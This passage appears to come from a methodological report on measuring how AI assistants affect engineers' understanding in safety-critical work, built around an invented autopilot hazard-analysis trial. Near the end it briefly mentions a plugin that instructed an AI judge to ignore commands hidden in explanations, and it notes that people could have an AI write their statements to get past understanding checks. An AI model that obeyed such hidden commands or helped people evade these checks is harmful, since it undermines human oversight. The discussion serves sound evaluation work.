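The objection is weaker when the engineer's job is to catch the assistant's mistakes, because having the tool doesn't help when the tool is wrong. Sánchez reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and that wrong advice still misled doctors trained in how AI works. He cautions that this evidence comes from small, non-randomised or single studies. Yao likewise cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer. Newer models make fewer such mistakes,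 but an assessor's job is to catch the ones that remain.

An unaided test shows whether the assessor knows enough to notice a mistake, but she may know enough and still accept a wrong answer from the assistant. The evaluator should therefore also run a challenge session in which she uses the assistant and some of its answers are wrong.

The objection is weakest when someone has to act as soon as the tool fails. A call-centre worker can take longer over a chat during an outage, but an engineer monitoring a test flight may have only a few minutes to decide whether an unexpected disconnection makes it unsafe to continue. A tool can also fail without anyone noticing. Sánchez describes a hospital system for predicting sepsis that scored only 0.63 in an independent check, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem.

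People learn from some work that looks clerical. Yao describes how robotic surgery let senior surgeons control whole operations from a console, which left trainees with less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. A junior engineer may likewise need to draft several hazard tables herself before she can judge one from an AI assistant, even if the company never asks her to draft another.

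For each task, the evaluator should ask how soon someone would have to take over, for how long, and which documents they would have, and can then test people under those conditions. The engineer monitoring the flight might get ten minutes, no warning, and only the documents she keeps in the control room. The assessor could have a day's notice and the whole safety case.

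## Separating the effect on understanding from the effect on the work

Suppose engineers who used an AI tool score 15 points lower on an unassisted test of the autopilot than engineers who didn't. The company still can't tell what to change. People with AI usually finish sooner, so they spend less time with the system. They often read a different document, one the tool wrote. They also decide how to use the tool, and those who delegate the most may already have been weaker engineers. To find out what the tool itself does to understanding, an evaluator has to plan the comparison around these differences before anyone starts work.

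### Time

In an invented trial, engineers analyse the same part of the autopilot and then take the same test without the tool. The job normally takes about ten hours unaided and six hours with the tool. The evaluator randomly assigns each engineer to work with or without the tool, and for either six or ten hours. The average test scores are as follows.

| | 6 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 62% | 70% |
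| With the tool | 55% | 66% |

A company that adopts the tool and lets the schedule shrink moves from 70% to 55%, a loss of 15 points. How much of that comes from the lost time depends on the order of subtraction:

- Shorten the time first, then add the tool: 70 → 62 → 55, or 8 points for time and 7 for the tool.
- Add the tool first, then shorten the time: 70 → 66 → 55, or 4 points for the tool and 11 for time.

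Both calculations are correct. They differ because the extra four hours add 8 points for someone working alone and 11 for someone with the tool. No single share of the loss can therefore be attributed to the tool, so the evaluator should choose the comparison that matches the company's decision.

| Decision | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the tool and cut the schedule to six hours | With the tool for 6 hours, against without it for 10 | −15 |
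| Adopt the tool but keep the ten hours | With the tool for 10 hours, against without it for 10 | −4 |
| Give the tool to a team that will only ever have six hours | With the tool for 6 hours, against without it for 6 | −7 |
| Give a team that already has the tool its four hours back | With the tool for 10 hours, against with it for 6 | +11 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a loss of 4 points to a buyer who will lose 15, because the buyer wants the tool to save time.

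Experiments that let people finish when they like measure the effect of adopting a tool, including the effect of spending less time on the task. In the student recall study by Bergh and Vassar, both groups took about four minutes over the easiest programming task. On the hardest, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.9 minutes and the others 11.4, and three of the ChatGPT users finished in under a minute. The ChatGPT group's lower recall could come from seeing the code for less time, thinking less about it, or both, and Bergh and Vassar say their design can't separate these explanations. The same doubt applies to the planted-bug results in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, since the assistant also shortened people's programming time. Less time on the task is a less likely explanation for Shen and Tamkin's result because, as Fan notes, the assistant didn't save their developers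 a significant amount of time.

This is hard to correct statistically afterwards. Bergh and Vassar deliberately chose not to match students on time spent or adjust their scores for it. On the hardest task, 11 minutes was typical for an unaided student but nearly twice the usual time for a student with ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user who took that long may have been struggling, or may have insisted on writing the code herself, so matching on time would compare different kinds of student. ChatGPT also affected how long students took, so adjusting for time would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

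Assigning the hours avoids this problem but creates a smaller one, because an engineer who finishes in six hours and has to stay for ten may spend the other four answering email. The evaluator should tell engineers how to use the extra time, such as by tracing each cause in the hazard table through the wiring drawings, and should record what they do. A fixed six hours also rushes slow engineers, so a company that won't enforce a time limit should add a group of engineers who have the tool and can stop when they like.

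### The document

When an assessor uses an AI assistant to review an AI-written hazard table, AI can affect the review through both the table and the assistant. The evaluator can separate these effects by independently varying whether AI wrote the table and whether the assessor uses the assistant.

| | Assessor reads alone | Assessor reads with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers wrote the table | Review as it was before AI | AI can affect only the reading |
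| An AI tool wrote the table | AI can affect only the text | AI can affect both |

Companies that compare their reviews before and after introducing AI are comparing the top left cell of this table with the bottom right. If the score falls, they won't know whether to remove the assistant or rewrite the tables the assessors read. To measure the effect of the assessor's assistant, they should have everyone read the same text and compare results along one row. To find out whether AI-written tables are harder to understand, they should give every assessor the same help, or none, and compare results down a column.

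*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of the second kind, with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some of them added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who extended them without AI. The new developers took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the original developer had used an assistant. The researchers estimated that any advantage of the AI-assisted code was at most small, and very uncertain.

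This is mildly reassuring about AI-written text, but it is only indirect evidence about understanding. A developer has to understand something about a program to extend it, but she may not need to understand the rest. The experiment also dates from late 2024, when most assistants completed lines or answered questions and the programmer still put the program together. A program that a coding agent wrote from one instruction might be harder for the next person to follow.

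An evaluator who tries this with hazard tables needs several written by AI and several written by people, because a single pair may differ for reasons unrelated to the use of AI, such as one engineer's habit of writing long sentences. The analysis should treat both tables and readers as sources of variation. The tables will also differ in quality. If the company wants to know what will happen in practice, the evaluator should leave the errors in. If it wants to know whether AI prose is itself harder to understand, two experts should first correct all the tables until they contain the same hazards. In either case, the evaluator should hide who wrote each table, because readers may be more suspicious of one labelled as AI-generated.

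When engineers write their own tables, the text depends on how each of them worked, so questions about each person's own document may differ in difficulty. For instance, an agent might write a longer program than a student would, which gives the tester more obscure parts to ask about. The evaluator can avoid this by asking everyone the same questions about the autopilot itself, such as what happens when one sensor reads 4 degrees too high. Whether an engineer knows this doesn't depend on how her table words it.

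### How people use the tool

Random assignment determines whether an engineer has the tool, but she decides how to use it. Fan's distinction between the assigned condition and the thinking people actually do, which Fan divides into parts such as planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting, matters most here. An engineer whose assistant only gives hints may click through them without thinking, while one whose assistant writes whole rows may check each row against the design data. In the research Fan reviewed, three experiments randomly assigned the kind of help people received, but none randomly assigned how people thought while using it.

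Shen and Tamkin's comparison of delegators with questioners is therefore not randomised. Bergh and Vassar's students also fell into two groups. Fifteen pasted in the task and accepted ChatGPT's solution, and 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. A made-up example shows how badly comparing such groups can mislead. Suppose 40 engineers have the tool, and how they use it doesn't affect their scores. Twenty are strong and would score 75%, and 20 are weak and would score 45%. Fifteen of the strong engineers ask the tool questions and the other five delegate to it, while 15 of the weak engineers delegate and the other five ask questions.

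- Questioners: (15 × 75 + 5 × 45) ÷ 20 = 67.5%
- Delegators: (5 × 75 + 15 × 45) ÷ 20 = 52.5%

The people who asked questions score 15 points higher, even though the example assumes that asking questions helped nobody. Testing everyone's general skill beforehand would show that much of this gap comes from skill, but the evaluator can't measure everything that leads people to ask questions, such as curiosity or having a quiet week at work.

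Assigning the way of working is safer. Fan suggests keeping the tool the same and varying how people are told to use it. The evaluator could have half the engineers write down the causes of each hazard before they see the tool's version, and let the other half work as they please. She should check the screen recordings to see who followed the instruction. If she uses software to classify the recordings, she should compare a sample of its classifications with human judgement. Fan learned this from a failed pilot that sorted descriptions of job tasks by their leading verb. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well (a kappa of 0.80), but the verb-based sorting matched their judgements only moderately (0.49). Fan also warns that if the software gives everyone with one version of the tool the same rating, it is probably detecting the version and not what people did.

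The main result should count each person in their assigned group, whether or not they used the tool. Bergh and Vassar left out one student who had access to ChatGPT and never used it. Leaving out one student out of 31 makes little difference. But if the most experienced third of a company's engineers never open the tool, leaving them out will make the group with the tool look worse than it is.

Comparing people by assigned group understates the effect of using the tool when some of the unaided group use it secretly, as about a quarter did in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots. Suppose everyone in the aided group uses the tool, a quarter of the unaided group does too, and the aided group scores 6 points lower. The groups differ in actual use by only 75 percentage points, so the estimated effect of use is −6 ÷ 0.75, or −8 points. This assumes that group assignment affects scores only through use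 of the tool. The evaluator should report both figures, because the company can control who gets the tool more easily than who uses it.

### When people know a test is coming

An engineer who expects questions about the autopilot may read the tool's output more carefully than she would in ordinary work. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) used a copying task followed by a surprise memory test. People copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, and could see only one window at a time. They could memorise several pictures at once or rely on the tablet and keep looking back. For half of them, the original took two seconds to open, which made them look back less. That half did worse at the copying but remembered the arrangements better in the test.

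Two further experiments, each with 172 people, examined what happens when people know about the memory test. When they could choose how to work, relying on the tablet still harmed their memory. But when the researchers forced people to look back as often as possible, those who knew about the test avoided almost all of the harm. An engineer whose tool drafts every row may likewise have no choice about relying on it. If she knows that a test is coming, she may study the draft. The evaluator could then find almost no loss of understanding, even if the tool does harm the understanding of people who expect no test.

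If the company plans to test assessors before every approval, people in the trial should know about the test too. Otherwise, an unannounced test gives a better picture of ordinary work. A surprise test is likely to work only once within a company. As with challenge sessions, the evaluator can ask people to agree in advance to further exercises without describing them. Grinschgl and colleagues replaced 14 participants who had expected the surprise test, so it is worth asking people afterwards whether they guessed.

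With enough participants, the evaluator could tell a random half of each group about the test in advance. If this closes the gap between the groups, announcing tests is an easy remedy for the company.

### Using the same people twice

Safety teams are small, so a crossover design is attractive. Every engineer analyses one system with the tool and another without it, and half of them start with the tool. Comparing each engineer with herself removes most of the effect of differences in ability. A crossover needs about 49 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.4 standard deviations, if each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. Separate groups would need about 196.

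The saving depends on the first analysis not affecting the second. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might, using the example of planning a short route on a map. People with a pen can mark the places they have to visit and see a good route almost at a glance, while people without one have to remember the places and plan piece by piece. The researchers reasoned that losing the pen should hurt more than gaining it helps, because people who have used the easy method keep trying to use it after it has stopped working.

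The same could happen with hazard analysis. Suppose engineers score 70% without the tool and 64% with it, a true effect of −6 points. Those who start with the tool then struggle without it and score only 66% on the unaided analysis. The average unaided score falls to 68%, so the crossover shows a loss of 4 points instead of 6. If instead the tool's table teaches people a good way to organise their next analysis, their unaided scores rise and the tool looks more harmful than it is.

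*The Comprehension Gap* used a crossover with randomised task order, but its statistical model left out uneven carry-over because the researchers didn't expect any. An evaluator who is less sure can compare the groups on their first analysis alone, because nothing has carried over yet. In the example, this comparison correctly gives −6, though less precisely than the full crossover would. If the decision is important, the evaluator should recruit enough people for this comparison. The two analyses must also concern different systems, because participants can't forget what they learned about the autopilot in the first one.

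### How many people to test

For two separate groups, a common formula gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The loss in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was about 0.74 standard deviations. Detecting a loss that large requires about 29 people per group, while detecting a loss of 0.4 requires about 98. Published losses may also be too large to use for planning, because small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the loss. Shen and Tamkin had 26 people in each group. If the true loss were 0.4, an experiment of that size would detect it only about 30% of the time, and only when the measured loss was roughly 0.55 or more. Fan recommends planning studies of ordinary use around effects of 0.1 to 0.2, because people use tools in so many different ways, and concludes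 that such studies need thousands of participants.

The four-group trial of the autopilot shows how much the number depends on the question. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the evaluator would need the following.

| Question | Difference | Engineers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| What does adoption cost, with the shorter schedule? | 15 points | 16 |
| What does the tool cost at six hours? | 7 points | 72 |
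| What does the tool cost at ten hours? | 4 points | 221 |
| Does the tool cost more at six hours than at ten? | 3 points (7 − 4) | 785 |

A single company can probably answer only the question about adoption. A group of companies, or a regulator, might manage the next one.

Testing participants' general skill beforehand and using the scores in the analysis can reduce the number of people a study needs. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores, this roughly halves the number. Asking each person more questions also helps, but it cannot make up for having only six engineers.

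Colleagues who share an office create the opposite problem. They discuss the autopilot over lunch, and an engineer working without the tool may hear about its list. Assigning whole teams to work with or without the tool reduces this leakage, but teammates resemble one another, so each extra member adds less information. With teams of five and a modest correlation of 0.2 between teammates, the evaluator needs 1.8 times as many people, or 176 per group instead of 98.

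### When no difference appears

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Bergh and Vassar found no significant difference in heart-rate measurements between their groups, but they had usable data from only 24 of their 55 students and rightly called the result inconclusive. Fan is similarly cautious about the hint-giving chatbot in Bastani's trial, describing its result as "suggesting, but not establishing" that the design helps.

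To claim that a tool does no serious harm to understanding, an evaluator must decide before the trial on a margin, the largest loss the company would accept. She then checks whether the 95% interval for the difference rules out a larger loss. With a margin of 5 points, four invented trials would lead to these conclusions.

| Difference (95% interval) | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (−12 to +8) | No | Inconclusive; the tool could cost 12 points or add 8 |
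| −1 (−4 to +2) | No | Any loss is probably smaller than the margin |
| −3 (−4.5 to −1.5) | Yes | A real loss, but an acceptable one |
| −9 (−12 to −6) | Yes | The loss is larger than the margin |

Someone who looked only at significance would pass the first tool and reject the third, which is the wrong way round.

The margin should depend on what the job requires. If an assessor who gets the heater circuit question wrong loses 5 points but shouldn't be approving flights, a 5-point margin is too generous. A question that important should have its own pass mark, as it would in a test of an individual assessor. It is also wise for someone other than the tool's sponsor to choose the margin.

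Stricter margins require more participants. If the tool truly makes no difference and the standard deviation is 15 points, showing that the loss is under 5 points takes about 141 people per group, and showing that it is under 3 points takes about 392. A company that can't test that many people can still publish its interval, but should say plainly that the trial hasn't ruled out a serious loss.

### Efficacy is easy to misjudge too

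A well-known trial from early 2025 suggests that it can also be hard to tell whether a tool saves time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced developers for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers could choose any tool, or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced.

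Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

The 19% figure was measured with tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting lesson is that skilled people misjudged how a tool affected their own speed, even though they could time themselves. They have much less evidence to use when judging how it affects their understanding.

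METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten developers from the original study (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change as well as a useful saving, so these results are inconclusive on their own. METR believes the true saving is probably larger, but considers the data unreliable because of which developers and tasks were missing.

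More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

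A trial of understanding would face the same difficulty. Engineers who can no longer imagine analysing an autopilot without the tool may refuse to join the unaided group, and they may be the ones whose understanding has suffered most. If so, the trial will make the tool look safer than it is. The evaluator should record how many people refused and why, and offer a short test to those who drop out.

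METR's method of assigning individual tasks doesn't transfer well either. It suits a study of speed, because each task has its own finishing time. But an engineer who learns about the autopilot from an unaided task on Monday still has that knowledge when she uses the AI tool on Tuesday, so a later test of her understanding can't separate the effects of the two conditions. A trial of understanding has to assign people, teams or whole systems instead.

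Time saved can also be the wrong measure of efficacy. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value AI helped them create, which it distinguished from how much faster they worked. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data that she would never have built by hand. Counting all the hours that would have taken as time saved would overstate the benefit. Similarly, a safety engineer could generate 30 extra fault trees in an afternoon, but they count as efficacy only if they improve the analysis. The evaluator should therefore measure how many serious hazards the finished table covers correctly, as well as how long it took.

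### Reporting both results

Managers often want one number for each tool. Suppose the evaluator of the autopilot trial also measures the share of serious hazards that each engineer's table covers correctly and averages it with the understanding score. These figures are invented too.

| Way of working | Hazards covered | Understanding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool, 10 hours | 60% | 70% | 65% |
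| With the tool, 6 hours | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| With the tool, 10 hours | 78% | 66% | 72% |

Adopting the tool and cutting the schedule would give the company better hazard tables but engineers who understand the autopilot much less well. The average doesn't show this, because it stays the same. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, so anyone who sees the results before setting the weights can choose which option scores higher. If hazard coverage counts for 60% of the score, the six-hour option with the tool scores 67 and unaided work scores 64. If it counts for 40%, unaided work scores 66 and the six-hour option scores 63.

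A blended score also assumes that good tables can make up for poor understanding at a fixed rate. That assumption may be tolerable for an engineer who formats tables, but it makes little sense for the head of certification, because eight more hazards in the table won't help him answer a question about the one that worries the pilot.

The evaluator should show the results for understanding and for the work side by side, each with its own interval and margin, along with the hours people spent. She should also compare each person's two scores. If the engineers whose tables improved most are the ones whose understanding fell most, they may have accepted the tool's rows without working through them. If some engineers improved on both, the evaluator may find a way of working in their screen recordings that she can assign to people at random in the next trial.

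## What to do with the results

A trial produces two results, one for the work and one for understanding. Each can be better or worse than without the tool, so there are four possible findings.

| | Understanding is better | Understanding is worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is better** | Adopt the tool | Change the workflow and test again, or restrict the tool to some tasks |
| **Work is worse** | Use the tool for training and for questioning finished analyses | Reject the tool for this task |

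"Worse" means a loss larger than the margin the evaluator set before the trial. If the interval is too wide to tell whether the loss exceeds that margin, the company can limit the tool to low-risk work while she collects more data.

A company that adopts a tool because both results improved should keep the conditions of the trial. The finding applies to the version tested and the hours people had, and a new version or a shorter schedule could reverse it.

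A tool that produces poor work may still teach people something. An engineer could have it question her about a hazard table she has already written, and keep the tool's text out of the safety case.

If both results are worse, the company should reject the tool for the task in the trial. The same tool might still be good at something else, such as checking that every row points to an existing requirement.

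### When the work improves but understanding falls

This finding is the hardest to act on because rejecting the tool also has a drawback. In the invented autopilot trial, adopting the tool with a six-hour schedule improved the hazard tables but lowered understanding by 15 points. If a company rejected the tool, its hazard tables would miss a larger number of serious hazards.

The simplest remedy is to restore the original ten hours. When people had the tool and that much time, the loss was only 4 points and the tables were slightly better still. A company that wants better tables more than faster ones could make this its only change, provided that a larger trial showed that the remaining loss was within its margin.

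If the loss is still too large, the next step depends on whose understanding fell. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a medical study, shows why this matters. The 46 doctors in the study answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model cited a source that supported its answer, doctors adopted correct advice more often (77%, against 34% without such a source) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, against 92%).

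If the citations caused both changes, they raised accuracy by 43 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 57 when the model was wrong. They would improve accuracy overall only if the model was right in more than 57% of the cases where it and the doctor disagreed and one of them was right. A good model could easily be right that often. But an independent assessor is needed for the cases where the tool is wrong, so a tool that improves the average result could still make her much less useful. The study measured reliance, not understanding, but a company faces the same trade-off when a tool leaves its assessors understanding less.

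The company could let engineers draft with the tool but give it to assessors only after they have recorded their own judgement. It could also restrict the tool by subject. If engineers mainly lost marks on questions about the new sensor logic, they could write the rows on that logic themselves and let the tool draft the rows on familiar actuators. If people in a role still fall below the pass mark for that role after such changes, the company should reject the tool for them, however good the tables are.

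### Designed friction

Designed friction means building pauses, prompts or demands for explanation into a workflow to stop people from passively accepting AI output. Bloomfield proposes it as a protection against epistemic debt, a term he took from research on novice programmers. The best evidence that designed friction works comes from that same research.

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, randomly assigned 78 novices to three groups of 26 and gave them 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. One group had no AI. Another could insert code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one click. The third had the same assistant but had to explain why the code worked before inserting it. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions from GPT-4o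 and had to try again.

The experimenter then removed the AI, planted a bug in everyone's application and gave them 30 minutes to fix it.

| | No AI | AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| People who fixed the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Having to explain the code raised the repair rate by 38 percentage points (rough 95% interval 14 to 63) and had little effect on the quality of the application. The group that gave explanations took about 16 minutes longer than the other AI group but still finished faster than the group without AI.

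However, the design probably exaggerates the benefit. The prompt asked people how the code handled "state updates", which in this application included changes to the record of a student's chosen courses. The experimenter later planted the bug in those updates, so the explanations had already directed people to that part of the program. Of the people in the explanation group who fixed the bug, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the prompt. The benefit might have been much smaller if the bug had been in the login page.

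The extra 16 minutes are another possible cause. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption itself may have helped, whatever people had to write.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week. In one group, a chatbot acted as a tutor until the person's draft contained a position and a supporting point, and only then would it write text. Another group could have the chatbot write text after a matched delay, whatever they had written. Everyone then worked without AI to judge eight AI-generated passages, four of which contained errors.

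People who had to develop a position first spent more time writing than those with an ordinary chatbot but less time checking the passages, and total time did not differ significantly. They also checked faster than the delayed group and were better at identifying the type of error in a passage, although the two groups were about equally accurate at spotting errors. This suggests that early effort can save time later, but it is only weak evidence of better understanding. Su and colleagues recruited the delayed group separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

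Earlier researchers called such prompts cognitive forcing functions, and mostly measured whether people accepted wrong advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. The prompts reduced over-reliance on AI, which explanations had failed to do, but did not eliminate it.

A newer experiment gives less reason for confidence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some had no questions. None of the three groups with questions accepted faulty work significantly more or less often than the group without them.

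Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt because people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered "what if" questions. But when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people with no questions (odds ratio 0.45). Because the simple and adjusted comparisons point in opposite directions, the experiment doesn't support choosing either prompt.

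Friction can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made people more inclined to accept a machine's advice, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

### Irritation, and whether the benefit lasts

In the programming trial, people who had to explain their code needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass, and 72% of them at first called the prompt annoying or an obstacle. Most of the rejected explanations (62%) just repeated the request to the AI or the names of variables.

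How much people like a prompt isn't a good basis for keeping or removing it. Participants in Ghosh's experiment rated the "what if" questions more helpful than the search for assumptions, but those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most faulty work. Irritation still matters, because annoyed people look for ways around a prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a prompt may improve the average result in an experiment while experienced reviewers learn to type meaningless text to get past it.

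None of these experiments shows that the benefit lasts. Sankaranarayanan tested people immediately after they had built the application, and Su's participants did everything in about an hour. The experiments also don't show whether a prompt still makes people think the fiftieth time they see it. Sankaranarayanan suggests reducing the demands as people become more competent, but has not tested this. It could limit the irritation and the meaningless answers.

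An evaluator could fill some of these gaps with her own trial. In one group, each engineer lists the causes of uncommanded pitch down before the tool shows her its own. Each time she wants to accept a row from the tool, she must first answer a new question about how the autopilot would behave. A second group gets the same tool with an equally long delay but no questions, and a third gets the tool with neither.

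The final test should cover parts of the autopilot that the prompts never mentioned. The evaluator should repeat the test with new questions two months later and check whether people's answers to the prompts are becoming shorter and more alike.

### What an assessor can ask about a submitted analysis

Outside a trial, an assessor usually receives a finished analysis without having observed the work behind it. ONR's 2026 consultation draft includes an expectation that AI use be disclosed. This would help a little, but an assessor who read that AI helped to write section 4 still would not know who understands that section.

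Siddique suggests that assessors ask how people and the AI divided each activity, whether the AI is good enough to justify letting it go first, and how much of the content came from the AI with only light editing. The second question is hard to answer because nobody knows what share of all hazards a tool finds. To answer the other two, assessors need records that the company has to keep from the start.

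| Question | Record to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which rows did the AI draft first? | The tool's original output, dated and unedited | Nobody kept it |
| What did people find on their own? | Notes from before anyone saw the AI's output | Every "human" hazard rewords one of the AI's |
| What did people change or reject, and why? | A log with a reason for each decision | People accepted 200 suggestions and rejected none |
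| Who can defend each row? | A named person, and whether she understands the row herself or relies on someone else | The same busy manager's name is on every row |

The records can be misleading. Someone may have filled in the whole log the night before the review, and a short list of human findings may only mean that the AI's list was thorough. The Embassy of Good Science recommends parallel manual analyses to check AI-supported results. Repeating one part of the analysis by hand would give the assessor a fresh list to compare with the AI's.

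She should also choose some rows at random and question the people named beside them. Suppose nobody can defend six of the table's 30 rows. She has a 70% chance of picking at least one of those six if she asks about five rows, and a 93% chance if she asks about ten. She should include a question about a change to the system.

An engineer has done her job on a row if she can defend it, whether she or the AI drafted it. Even perfect records of the row's origin don't make up for being unable to defend it.

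### Approving the tool or the whole workflow

Companies in safety-critical industries already have to show that they can trust some of their software tools. This usually means asking whether a tool could produce wrong output and whether somebody would catch it. Siddique says that Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes this approach, as does a 2026 committee draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, which covers AI-based software tools in its Annex C. The draft may change before publication.

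These questions suit a program that converts a safety case from one notation to another, but they work less well for a tool that drafts hazard tables. Siddique points out that a plausible but incomplete list doesn't count as a malfunction, even if it stops the reviewer from looking further, an effect he calls the competence shadow. He also says the standards assume a single way of working, in which the AI drafts and a person reviews.

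He therefore proposes qualifying the whole workflow. For the autopilot, the approval might specify the tool's version, the activities it may be used for, who works first, how many hours they get and which tests they have to pass. A new model or a shorter schedule would require a new approval.

Specifying the hours in the approval may be the most useful part. Siddique describes managers cutting the time for an analysis from 40 hours to 24, then cutting it again because the finished table shows no harm. If the approval specified 40 hours, someone would have to justify the cut before making it.

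But approving a workflow on paper doesn't show that people follow it. An engineer under pressure may open the AI's list before writing her own, then record the dates as if she had written hers first. It can also be hard to separate the tasks the AI may do from those it may not. A company might let the AI tidy the format of a hazard table, and the AI might merge "sensor reads high" with "sensor freezes", which have different safeguards. Siddique accepts that these limits need their own review. His formulas also can't yet set a minimum number of hours, because nobody has measured the values they need.

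For drafting and reviewing hazards, the company should approve both the tool and the workflow. A good workflow doesn't help much if the tool makes up test results, and people may be unable to explain the table even when the tool is reliable. For the notation converter, approving the tool is probably enough.

### How people could game the tests

Once a test affects a decision, some people will try to pass it without understanding the system, most easily by rehearsing known questions. To make this harder, the evaluator can draw questions from a large bank, change the numbers each time and keep some changes to the system hidden. Researchers already use several versions of a test in experiments, though sometimes for other reasons. Su and colleagues, for example, used four sets of passages to balance the material. Some rehearsal is useful, because an engineer who prepares by running sensor faults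 in the simulator will learn how the autopilot works.

Managers may use low scores against staff. If engineers think an honest answer could hurt their chances of promotion, they will list fewer gaps in their understanding. When the purpose is to judge a tool, the evaluator should give managers only group results, although withholding individual scores from managers seems to be untested in safety assurance. When an assessor must pass the test before approving a flight, the person who authorises assessors needs to know whether she passed, and a failure should lead to training and another test. Airports already retrain and retest baggage screeners who miss too many of the threats inserted to test them.

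Examiners may depend on the same AI tool that wrote the analysis. If its hazard table and answer key both leave out icing, an engineer who mentions icing could lose marks. Sankaranarayanan used an AI judge from a different company's model family to avoid a judge that favoured its own style, but did not test whether this made the marking fairer. Two models can also miss the same things. It is safer to have people mark the answers without AI, using a key from the design data. The evaluator could also check the markers by slipping a few fluent but wrong answers into each batch, though this still needs a trial.

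People may also get an AI to write their statement of understanding. The plugin in the programming trial blocked people who tried to insert code without explaining it, and instructed the judge to ignore commands hidden in an explanation. But as Sankaranarayanan describes it, the plugin would not have stopped anyone from asking Claude to write the explanation.

When a written statement is used for a safety decision, its author should have to defend it in person without the AI tool. Barrett and colleagues include such a defence in their method, but nobody has taken their tests. The examiner could change one assumption in the statement and ask the author to revise the conclusion on the spot. If she can, it matters little whether an AI helped with the wording.

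### How much testing a decision deserves

Testing everyone on every change would take time away from the decisions that matter most. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues against applying the same friction everywhere, because reviewers who face a new prompt and an impossible deadline may have less time to think about the most serious cases.

We can use the programming trial to estimate roughly when friction is worth the time it takes. The prompts took about 16.4 minutes per person and prevented about 38.5 failed repairs per 100 people. If every application will someday need an unaided repair, the prompts save time overall when a failed repair wastes more than 43 minutes (16.4 ÷ 0.385). If only one in ten will need one, a failure has to waste about seven hours. If only one in a thousand will, it has to waste about 710 hours, which is still very little compared with the loss of an aircraft.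 The trial probably exaggerates the benefit, but these figures show why a prompt may be worthwhile for an autopilot but not for an internal web page.

*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how independently the model works, how much its output affects and how easily people can inspect it. An evaluator could use the same three criteria to decide how much to test. For the autopilot, the levels might look like this.

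| Decision | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in the hazard table | Software confirms that nothing else changed; nobody takes a test |
| Replace a sensor with a newer model of the same design | The engineer says which rows to reopen and answers a few questions about consequences |
| Change how the autopilot compares its sensors | The engineer and the assessor also explain the new logic, predict its behaviour and search for missing hazards |
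| Approve the first test flight | Everyone with a role in the decision takes the tests for that role, and the head of certification defends his statement without AI |

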